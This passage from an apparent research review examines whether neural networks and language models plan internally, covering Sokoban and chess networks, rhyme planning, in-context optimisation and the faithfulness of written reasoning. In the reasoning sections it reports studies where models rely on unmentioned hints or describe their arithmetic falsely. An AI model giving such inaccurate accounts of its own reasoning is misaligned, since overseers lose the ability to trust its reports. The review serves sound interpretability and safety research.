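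This variety fits a collection of specialised methods better than one uniform search procedure. But some heads matter for several distances at once, and Cruz suggests that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, in which case it doesn't need a separate mechanism for every distance.

A chess search has to consider the opponent's replies, because the value of a line depends on the best reply to it. The probes found information about the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line, but when these moves didn't share squares with other moves, replacing the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't reveal.

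Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that matter for one line often led the network to choose the other. We would expect this if the network compares lines, and it goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues had shown. But the same result could occur if two learned patterns each proposed a move and the stronger pattern determined the choice. A more demanding experiment would leave both lines intact, change only the network's evaluation of one line's final position, and check whether its preference between the lines shifts accordingly.

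### A new target or a new goal

Retargeting is the test for which both networks provide the least evidence. The Sokoban network does plan routes for a wide range of problems, including new arrangements of boxes and targets, and levels with five or six boxes instead of four. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, so that nothing could push the boxes, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. By Wentworth's definition, this range makes it a general-purpose search within a very narrow world.

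But all these levels have the same goal of getting boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues' edits made the agent take a worse route to that goal, and Taufeeque and colleagues' edits changed moves and routes. To test the goal itself, researchers could write a false target into the channels that represent target squares. If a route then extended backward from the false target and the agent delivered a box there, the network's search would be retargetable at least to any square on the board. Researchers have similarly redirected a maze-solving network by editing its activations.

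Giving the agent a different kind of goal would be harder. It has no channel for a goal such as keeping every box away from the walls, and its kernels would still connect boxes to targets. Leela would be even harder to redirect, because its training always rewarded winning and the target never appears as an object on the board. The experiments on its look-ahead changed which winning line it preferred, but they don't show whether the same machinery could look for a way to lose.

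### A test case for AI researchers

Taufeeque and colleagues end their slides by asking whether their network could serve as a test case for automated interpretability research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried something similar with the study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. They used a system called Station, in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents had no access to the web.

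Du and Chung divided the original study's findings into 11 parts before the runs. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% with the same experiment time. Those systems often chose unsuitable facts to probe for at the start, which limited all their later work. When Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms that keep Station's agents from dropping a difficult line of research too early, Station's score fell to 57.9%.

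Station did best at finding information about future moves in the activations. It had more trouble with interventions that change the plan, and it never discovered that the network searches from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper was already public when the agents' models were released, so the models may have been trained on it. But if the agents were only recalling the paper, it is odd that they missed one of its main results.

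The scores measure agreement with one earlier study, and a language model did most of the grading, although human experts who checked a sample largely agreed with it. Station's success therefore only modestly supports the claim that the Sokoban network plans. Its results are better evidence of how difficult the work is, since the agents could usually decode parts of a plan but struggled to explain how the network had made it.

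## Planning inside language models and in their written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers say that it plans or searches when it prepares a word that it will write later, compares possible answers internally before giving one, or writes out its reasoning and tries one approach after another until something works. Some researchers also use "mesa-optimisation" for a model that fits a formula to the data in its input, which isn't planning.

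### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyming verse is a convenient way to test whether a model plans a word in advance, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line and the earlier words have to lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of this line without planning the rhyme and chosen a rhyming word only at the end.

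Single neurons in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of Haiku. The substitute is built from 30 million "features", artificial units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The researchers used it to trace which features had led to "rabbit", then tested the result by altering those features in Haiku itself.

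The trace led back to the line break, where features for the rhyme with "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which contributed to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

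The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, when they injected "green" after a line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

By the tests in the previous section, Haiku represents a future word, and the representation affects what it writes. The mechanism is also retargetable to a small extent, since the model can write a sensible line towards a word someone else has chosen. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker. It has two candidate words active at once, but the experiments don't show that it predicts the line each would lead to. It may choose one simply because that word is more strongly associated with the first line.

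Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features didn't capture the plan. They chose their examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts where their method gave them satisfying insight. The couplet therefore shows that this kind of planning can occur, but we can't infer from it how often it does.

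### What counts as planning a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the example into a general definition. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to write that word later, beyond the next token.
- *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

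When a model reads "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" before any other city too, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

Under this definition, a probe's ability to predict a model's later words is also not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning.

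This objection may apply to an experiment by Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to list 60 guesses at the heights of random people in the UK. The models' activations predicted the next few guesses much better than distant ones. Predictions eight tokens ahead, or nearly three guesses, improved as the list grew, eventually explaining about 80% of the variation for one model and nearly all of it for the other. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that a model follows its plans more consistently once most of the context is its own text. But they always used the model's most probable next token, and a list written this way might settle into a repeating pattern, which would make later guesses predictable without a plan.

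### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested their definition on five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" correctly, the model has to have "accountant" ready.

All five models did well when the right article was "a", which is much more common in English than "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of them.

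The smaller models could often compute the answer but did not choose earlier words to fit it. Another task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog remained, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned word before the model had written the article. Switching these features off made the larger models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying the features' strength by five when a model had been wrong greatly improved its answers, even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. So the middle-sized models seem to have the same mechanism, but few of its features are active when they fail. Neither switching the features off nor boosting them made much difference in the "a" cases, probably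 because the model writes "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested one simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, as a learned association. When they blocked the feature's effects on other features, most of its influence disappeared, so it seems to work largely through features that select the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that would not explain the example with the dogs, because "is 1" is unlikely to be treated as a single word.

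Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning mechanism used for every task. When they asked in Spanish for the sea animal with eight tentacles ("el pulpo"), the planning features responded to the animal's English name, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help the model choose between "el" and "la". The results on this task were weaker. The researchers think these models learn to plan separately for each common kind of task.

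### Couplets without preparation

When writing rhymes, the same models came closer to improvising than to planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines. The largest model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line. The models then retrieved the sound to match and produced a word with that sound.

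To check for planning, the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. If the line ended in "stayed", for instance, they could suppress the features for that sound and add those for another, such as "-ight". The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the condition for forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed too.

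The words the model wrote while it was steered towards a new rhyme didn't prepare for that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the model finish both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme equally often with both. Without steering, it finished the line it had written for the new rhyme with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

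They found some signs of shorter plans in the larger models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active slightly before the model wrote that word. When the researchers strengthened such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes wrote a whole suitable phrase, such as "in the night".

*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It uses a similar definition of planning, in which the intermediate words have to make the planned word more likely. The studies used different interventions and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but it remains uncertain how far small models prepare for a rhyme.

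### Where the rhyme is stored

In Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether open models also use the line break this way. For example, they recorded a model's activations as it read a line ending in "fear", then inserted some of them while it wrote the line after a similar one ending in "fright". If the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", to rhyme with "fear", the inserted activations had determined the rhyme.

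They did this with five pairs of lines and 20 completions per pair. The table shows how often the second line used the inserted rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
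| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect on the rhyme. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads do most of the copying. Changing only what they copied shifted the rhyme in 57% of completions, while replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer shifted it in 63%.

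In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break. The Qwen and Llama models didn't use that information there, though probes alone would have suggested that they did. In ordinary text, probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the models don't appear to encode every later word in advance.

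The experiment shows only where the information about the rhyme is, which is part of what Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. Gemma might store the rhyme at the line break, write the line without regard to it and use it only for the last word. A Llama model that keeps attending to "fright" might choose "night" halfway through the line and write towards it. So whether a model stores the rhyme at the line break doesn't show whether it plans the line. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model with 70 billion parameters is more than twice as large as Gemma.

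### Comparing answers without writing them

A model can also take several internal steps without searching. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first activates features for Texas and then combines them with "capital" to get Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The second step depends on the first, but the question has only one route to the answer, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

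Huginn, an experimental language model with 3.5 billion parameters, provides more evidence of comparison. Before it writes each token, it runs its activations repeatedly through the same four layers, so it can reuse a single procedure. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks how the model's preference among the answers to multiple-choice questions changes during these repetitions.

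At first, the probability was spread over several answers, and then one became the most likely. In 32% of cases, the model later switched from that answer to another, and these switches improved accuracy by 34%. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with unrelated ones, the exploratory phase became 54% shorter. When none of the answers was correct, the model never settled on one.

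Here the model selects among alternatives without writing anything. But the question supplies the alternatives, so the model only has to evaluate them. Its estimate for each answer might also become more accurate with every repetition, without any procedure for going back when an answer fails. To show planning, the model would have to generate its own sequences of steps and reject some because of where they lead.

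### Mesa-optimisation as fitting a formula

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, took the term "mesa-optimiser" from Hubinger and colleagues, but used it for a learned process that fits a formula. They trained transformers to continue artificial sequences of numbers. In the simplest version, each sequence follows a rule of the form "multiply the last item by W and add a little noise", with a new W for every sequence. The network can't memorise W, so it has to estimate it from the numbers it has already received.

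A standard way to do this is to choose the value Φ that minimises the squared error on past items:

L(Φ) = ½ × the sum of (next item − Φ × current item)²

Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2. This gives two examples, 8 followed by 4 and 4 followed by 2. If gradient descent starts from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.01, the first step gives Φ = 0.4, the second 0.48 and the third 0.496. The estimate of the next item, 2Φ, therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.96 to 0.992. The best value of Φ is 0.5, which gives the correct answer of 1.

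Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out such a step, taking the examples from its input and holding Φ only in its activations. A network they trained with a single such layer learned almost exactly this calculation. Deeper networks behaved like several steps of a somewhat more elaborate method, which standard seven-layer transformers also matched closely. In these transformers, probes could read the next item more accurately from the activations of later layers.

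*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the training data under which a one-layer network learns gradient descent, and finds that without this condition the network generally learns something else. Even a network that learns gradient descent recovers the rule that generated the data only under a further condition.

Later work built the procedure into the network. The layer in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best fit almost exactly for every token, rather than taking a few steps towards it. It uses an iterative solver that can stop when the error is small enough, so some sequences take more computation than others. Language models of this design, trained with up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than other recurrent designs but used more computation, and they were worse than ordinary transformers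 at recalling details from their input. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, have since derived a method for training networks from the same rule. Engineers supplied MesaNet's optimiser, and training determines only what the layer fits, so MesaNet, like TreeQN, isn't a mesa-optimiser in the sense of the 2019 paper.

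These networks optimise the fit between a formula and data they have already received. They don't choose actions, predict what different actions would lead to or prefer any outcome. They also use a fixed standard. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers a list of questions and answers instead of a sequence, the networks could still learn from the examples, but the fit was worse because they also treated each answer as if it led to the next question, which was unrelated.

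Whether this meets the 2019 definition depends on how broadly one reads it. Gradient descent on Φ searches a space of formulas for one with a low error, and von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a toy example of what Hubinger and colleagues described. But Oliver Sourbut would call fitting a line to data, which is almost the same calculation, a heuristic and not a search. A planner could use such a procedure to adapt its world-model to a new environment, for instance to learn how high a character jumps in the current level, but it would still need something else to choose the jump.

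### Written reasoning as a search

Many current language models write a chain of thought, a long passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers often train them to do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. If attempts that include checking or backtracking reach the right answer more often, training makes both more common, even if developers don't reward them directly.

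Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 72. It might write that 6 and 11 give only 66, that 7 and 10 give 70, and that 8 and 9 give 72. This is a search with separate steps:

1. *Propose.* A few forward passes produce a pair of numbers. The model's training makes some pairs more likely than others, so its proposals depend on a search heuristic.
2. *Check.* Further passes multiply the numbers and compare the result with 72.
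3. *Record.* The failed attempt stays in the text, where later passes can read it.
4. *Go back.* The model writes a phrase such as "let me try" and makes another proposal, perhaps closer to the target.

Writing also removes the limit on sequential steps in one forward pass, which helped the models of Xu and colleagues on star graphs.

### How systematic the search is

A systematic search keeps track of the remaining possibilities and doesn't try any of them twice. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that the reasoning models of that time searched unsystematically, missing important candidates, proposing invalid ones and repeating failed attempts. The paper concludes that their performance should fall exponentially as problems grow.

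To see why, suppose a problem consists of a series of choices, and the model considers the right option at each one 90% of the time. It then finds the solution in 59% of problems with 5 choices, but only 12% of those with 20. A systematic search would consider every option, but 20 choices with two options each give more than a million combinations, too many to write out. So a model also needs good heuristics or a way to divide the problem. The criticism concerns models from the first half of 2025, and later training may have reduced these faults.

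A poor behavioural heuristic can also determine whether a model searches or reasons straight through to an answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models trained on a mixture of texts from DeepSeek V3, which usually reasons straight through, and DeepSeek R1, which often goes back to check. The trained models learned both styles, but which one they used depended on irrelevant features of the wording, not the structure of the problem. They went back to check on simple factual questions, where this made their answers worse, and reasoned straight through arithmetic with altered rules, where checking would have helped.

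### When the answer depends on the text

Written reasoning that looks like a search is evidence of one only if the answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic doesn't match how it computes the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

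*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which language models often based their answer on a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a forum post about the work of Lindsey and colleagues, compares this to how a model plans a rhyme. In one maths example, Haiku appears to pick the number first and then write steps that lead to it, much as it picks "rabbit" and then writes a line that leads to that word. Such reasoning may involve planning, but the model is planning what to write, not using the written steps to find the answer.

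*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step of a model's written reasoning by its causal effect on the answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, about 35% of the steps had almost no effect. Most of the ineffective steps were intermediate calculations, but some were passages in which a model appeared to check its own work. Larger models generally had fewer ineffective steps. A low score can be misleading if another step contains the same information, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The paper therefore also considers whether a step is sufficient without the others.

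*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds bigger differences between models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the steps depended on each other and the answer depended on them. Grok-4's reasoning mode also writes out its thoughts, but only 1.4% of its steps were necessary when it judged whether a text was positive or negative. The paper concludes that the difference comes from reinforcement learning rather than from merely writing out the reasoning.

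That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the models differ in many other ways and companies disclose little about how they train them. The task also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps were necessary 54% of the time on school-level maths problems. A capable model can judge the tone of a review in one forward pass, without written reasoning. This fits an observation in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Evidence from easy tasks may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on written reasoning for hard ones.

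### Where the planner is

In the example with 17 and 72, no single forward pass performs the whole search. One pass produces part of a proposal, another produces part of a check, and each may rely on learned rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. The text contains the proposals and checks made so far. Levy and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. On this view, the planner is the model together with its text and the loop that feeds each token back in.

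Like Leela's policy network, a language model's weights can serve as either kind of heuristic, since they can produce an answer directly or supply the steps of a written search. But while Leela's programmers wrote its search procedure, a reasoning model's programmers wrote only the loop that adds one token at a time, and the model learned during training when to propose a step, check it or go back.

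When a system's answer depends on its written search, there is good reason to call the whole system a mesa-optimiser, because it compares alternatives against a standard and training produced the procedure. The standard is even easier to find than in the Sokoban network, because the requirement that the product be 72 is written in the text. Hubinger and colleagues required the search to be internal to the system, which it is if the system includes the text. If only the network's activations count, the same behaviour doesn't qualify, although it is just as effective.

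The system is also retargetable, since a user can give it a different problem by writing another sentence. This makes it closer to general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense than any of the game-playing networks. But the target in the example, 72, comes from the user and lasts for only one problem. The search therefore doesn't show that the model has a lasting objective of its own, which is the main concern in most discussions of mesa-objectives.

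Vendrov's reservation about searches with an excellent starting point applies when a model's first proposal is nearly always right and the rest of the text only confirms it. The case for calling the process a search gets stronger as the alternatives the model actually uses to reach its answer become longer and more varied.

### How far the results reach in late 2026

The evidence about internal planning comes from models well behind the frontier of October 2026. Haiku, which Anthropic's own researchers studied with access to its activations, is two years old. The open models in the rhyming experiments have at most 70 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen had trained features for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they considered these models too weak for more complex planning tasks.

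Larger models may plan further ahead, since planning improved with size within the Qwen-3 family, but the Llama results show that size alone doesn't predict the mechanism. How a model is trained could matter more. Ordinary language-model training supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that wrongly prefers "a" before "accountant" never has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text puts more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from what it wrote. Developers now use a lot of such training, so results from Qwen-3 may underestimate how much the newest models plan internally.

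Researchers can run experiments on written reasoning with more models than they can examine internally, because testing how answers depend on the text doesn't require access to a model's activations. They have run such tests on GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, both from 2026. But if removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have reached the answer internally by searching, applying a rule or recalling it, and the text doesn't show which. For most frontier models, only the developers can run the experiments that would show this.

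## Which part decides when planner and heuristics disagree

A network that contains a planner may not act on its plans. In the platform game, the planner may predict that a jump will end on the spikes while an older rule still triggers the jump, and the network can output only one action. Three accounts predict different outcomes. Ruthenis expects the planner to take over, while the blogger Scott Alexander expects the older rules to prevail for a long time before that happens. In shard theory, which explains values as learned drives that depend on context, the planner is a tool of those drives, so it doesn't compete with them.

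### The argument that the planner takes over

In Ruthenis's story, the heuristics have more influence than the planner at first. The planner is new and useful in few situations, so the network gives it little weight. Training then shifts weight towards whichever part leads to more reward.

Ruthenis expects the planner to win because it changes which situations the network meets. For example, it might find a route along a high ledge that the heuristics would never have led to. The heuristics work badly there because training tuned them for other situations, while the planner still works. Training then gives the planner more weight, and the planner leads the network further from familiar situations, which makes the heuristics even less useful. The planner also gains the ability to rewrite some of the heuristics. Ruthenis compares this to humans, whose planning created societies and technologies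 unlike anything their instincts evolved for.

Suppose the rules succeed in 95% of familiar situations and 20% of new ones, and the planner succeeds in 80% of both. If 30% of situations are new, the rules alone succeed 72.5% of the time and the planner alone 80%. A network that uses its rules in familiar situations and its planner in new ones succeeds 90.5% of the time. If the network can tell the two kinds of situation apart, training should favour this division over giving the planner complete control.

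New situations also become familiar. Once training has included the high ledge often enough, the network can learn rules for it, which take less computation than planning. AlphaZero's policy network learns from search results in this way, and the agent in Hanna and Corrado's model stops thinking once its policy is good enough. The planner therefore keeps gaining control only if it finds new situations faster than the network learns rules for them. This is more plausible in an open-ended environment than in a game with a fixed set of levels.

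### Weakness of will

Alexander gives nearly the same account in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, but emphasises the period before the planner wins. He suggests that the "I" that exerts willpower is the mind's planning module, which makes long-term plans and competes with instincts such as the urge to binge on Doritos. Which side wins depends partly on hard-coded rules and partly on which has been reinforced more in the past. He calls this his best guess and says he doesn't know how true it is.

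Alexander applies the idea to AI trained by gradient descent. A newly formed planner would be worse than the older reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. With enough training, the system should come to favour the planner, but a real system may not get enough. He therefore thinks we might get AIs with weak willpower before we get single-minded ones.

The comparison with humans is weak in one respect, because gradient descent can change the weights behind a heuristic whenever that heuristic reduces the training score. A person can't delete a craving by deciding to, and evolution changes instincts only over many generations. A heuristic that often overrules better plans should therefore not last long in a network. One that does so only in rare situations may last longer, because training seldom penalises its mistakes. If a well-trained network's heuristics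 still overrule better plans, we should expect this where a usually reliable heuristic happens to be wrong.

Human weakness of will tends to involve conflicting goals, such as enjoying a snack and staying healthy. But a network's reflexes and planner may both serve the same training objective, in which case deferring to a reflex would be a mistake about how to achieve a goal rather than a conflict between goals.

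### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their view that human values are shards, which are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this produces a shard that influences decisions involving friends.

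The theory is also meant to cover AI. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes the programme's aim as explaining how the reinforcement a learner receives relates to the values it ends up with. Alexander compares training with evolution, but the podcast AXRP (2023) introduces Pope's approach as comparing training with what a person learns within a lifetime.

Turner and Pope describe the choice of a plan as a kind of bidding. A child's juice shard supports plans that the child's world-model predicts will lead to juice, and may oppose others. Suppose the child can visit a friend who has a little juice or stay home with a full carton. The juice shard gives the visit 2 points and staying home 4, while a friendship shard gives the visit 3 points and staying home none, so the child visits the friend, by 5 points to 4. On a day when nothing activates the friendship shard,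 the child stays home, by 4 points to 2. The planner predicts the same consequences on both days, and the choice changes only because different shards are active.

Neuroscientists have described the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in similar terms. Separate regions bid for actions such as tracking prey or fleeing, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. These regions compete over the next movement, whereas shards influence whole plans, such as the visit to the friend, which partly satisfies both of the child's shards.

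In the forum critique *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) asks whether the theory is true of humans and objects that it leaves out top-down influences in the brain. These influences might make values less tied to the contexts in which a person learned them. For example, someone who adopts a general principle of honesty may apply it in situations where honesty has never brought a reward.

Planning may also give some shards an advantage over others. Suppose a person who wants to lose weight decides to stop buying snacks. If their snack shard is active only when they see snacks, it may not influence that decision. Shards that favour long-term outcomes could gain control this way, much as in the takeover Ruthenis describes. A defender of shard theory could reply that several such shards might share control, so the system needn't have a single goal.

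Shard theory would be easier to test if it specified what counts as a shard inside a network, because almost any decision can be described after the fact as the result of bidding among shards. A useful test would be to identify a supposed shard's activations in advance, suppress them, and check whether the network's choices change only in the contexts where that shard should be active.

### Pursuing a goal without searching

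If a system's heuristics override its planner, the system may still pursue a goal effectively. Demski distinguishes between mesa-search, in which a learned system searches internally for good options, and mesa-control, in which it steers towards an outcome whether or not it searches. He bases this on the distinction between selection and control that he drew in *Selection vs Control*, and applies it to learned systems.

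A mesa-controller can have a world-model and an explicit target without comparing alternative plans. For example, the platform agent could have rules that bring it back towards the exit whenever something pushes it off course. If those rules overrode its planner, the agent would head for the exit even if the planner's goal were to spare the vases.

A mesa-controller might be less consistent than a searching system in unfamiliar situations. If someone swapped the left and right buttons, a planner that learned about the change could work out which buttons to press to follow the same route, while an agent using fixed rules would go the wrong way.

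The line between planner and heuristics is not always clear. A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum post about networks that learn to learn, suggests that parts capable only of control might together approximate a search. The Sokoban network comes close to this, since simple local rules extend and erase its routes. Its heuristics are the planner's components, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two decides.

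In hierarchical reinforcement learning, which the same comment mentions, one policy chooses a tactic, and each tactic is itself a policy for choosing actions. This design has an explicit part that decides which tactic is in control. In 2015 it was reasonable to ask how likely the models of 2020 were to work this way, but according to the comment, the approach has mostly not helped.

### An arbitration rule based on uncertainty

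Neuroscience offers a more exact proposal for dividing control. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) tried to explain why rats sometimes keep working for food they no longer want.

In these experiments, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. Researchers then make the food less attractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever, without delivering food that could teach them something new. The rats press much less after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training.

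Daw and colleagues explain this with two controllers. A tree-search controller uses a model of the task to predict what each action leads to, so its estimate for the lever falls as soon as the food loses its value. A caching controller stores a single value for each action, learned from past rewards. It has no record of which food the lever produces, so its estimate doesn't change until the rat presses the lever and experiences the result.

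Each controller estimates Q(s,a), the probability that action a in situation s will eventually lead to reward. It also keeps track of the variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain it is. The arbitration rule is

Q(s,a) = the tree-search estimate, if its variance is lower; otherwise the cached estimate

The animal then chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where β determines how strongly it favours the best action.

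Suppose β is 5, both controllers' estimates for pressing the lever start at 0.8, and the only alternative has a value of 0.2. With these values, the rat presses 95% of the time. After the food loses its appeal, the tree-search estimate for pressing drops to 0.1 while the cached estimate stays at 0.8. For simplicity, we assume the variances stay the same.

| Training | Tree-search variance | Cache variance | Estimate used after the change | Chance of pressing |
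|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1, from tree search | 38% |
| Extensive | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.8, from the cache | 95% |

The cache starts out uncertain because it learns slowly, and it becomes more certain with training. In tree search, one new experience can immediately change the estimates for all the actions that lead up to it, whereas cached values pass the information back gradually. But tree search introduces some calculation error at every step it looks ahead, and more training doesn't remove this error, so the cache can eventually become the more reliable of the two.

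The model also explains some exceptions. Even after long training, rats seem to stay sensitive to the food's value when collecting it from the tray, because this action is closer to the reward than pressing the lever and so takes less search. Few published results support this exception, and the evidence is weaker than for the second. Rats also stay sensitive when they have two actions that produce two different foods, because they have less experience with each.

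Lesion studies suggest that the two controllers are at least partly separate. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum still respond to changes in the food's value after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex and connected areas makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to such changes. Lesions in another prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, bring back goal-directed behaviour in rats that had formed a habit, so this area may help determine which controller acts.

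Under this rule, neither controller is permanently in charge. Long training on a stable task favours habit, contrary to Ruthenis's prediction, but unexpected changes favour tree search, as he would expect. The outcome depends largely on whether each controller's uncertainty is accurate. In the example, the cache has a low variance after long training, although its estimate is now badly wrong.

Daw and colleagues also assume that both controllers have the same goals, and they contrast this with theories in which impulses interfere with a rational system. Their rule therefore doesn't settle what happens when a planner and a set of drives have different goals.

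Engineers can build a similar arbiter into an artificial agent. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that search for a hidden target. An arbiter blends the values from a planner and a habit system according to how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. A third component then adds a reflex-like bias towards or away from places with certain radio signals. The arbiter weighs only the planner against the habits, so this bias still influences the choice even when the planner gets full weight. Shan and colleagues report that the agents learned faster and more safely than standard ones, and moved smoothly from exploring to acting on plans.

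### Leela finds the right move and plays another

In the policy network of the chess program Leela, different layers can rank different moves first, and no component was designed to choose between them. Sandmann and colleagues found each layer's top move by switching off the contributions of later layers and passing the activations to the normal output. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

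They collected 8,648 such positions for closer study. Each has one clearly best line and is hard to judge without considering future moves. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played, so the network can follow the winning line when someone else starts it. The network solves another 23,601 puzzles of the same type.

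In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves giving up material. In 68.3%, the network instead chooses a quiet move. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

### Testing whether look-ahead had failed

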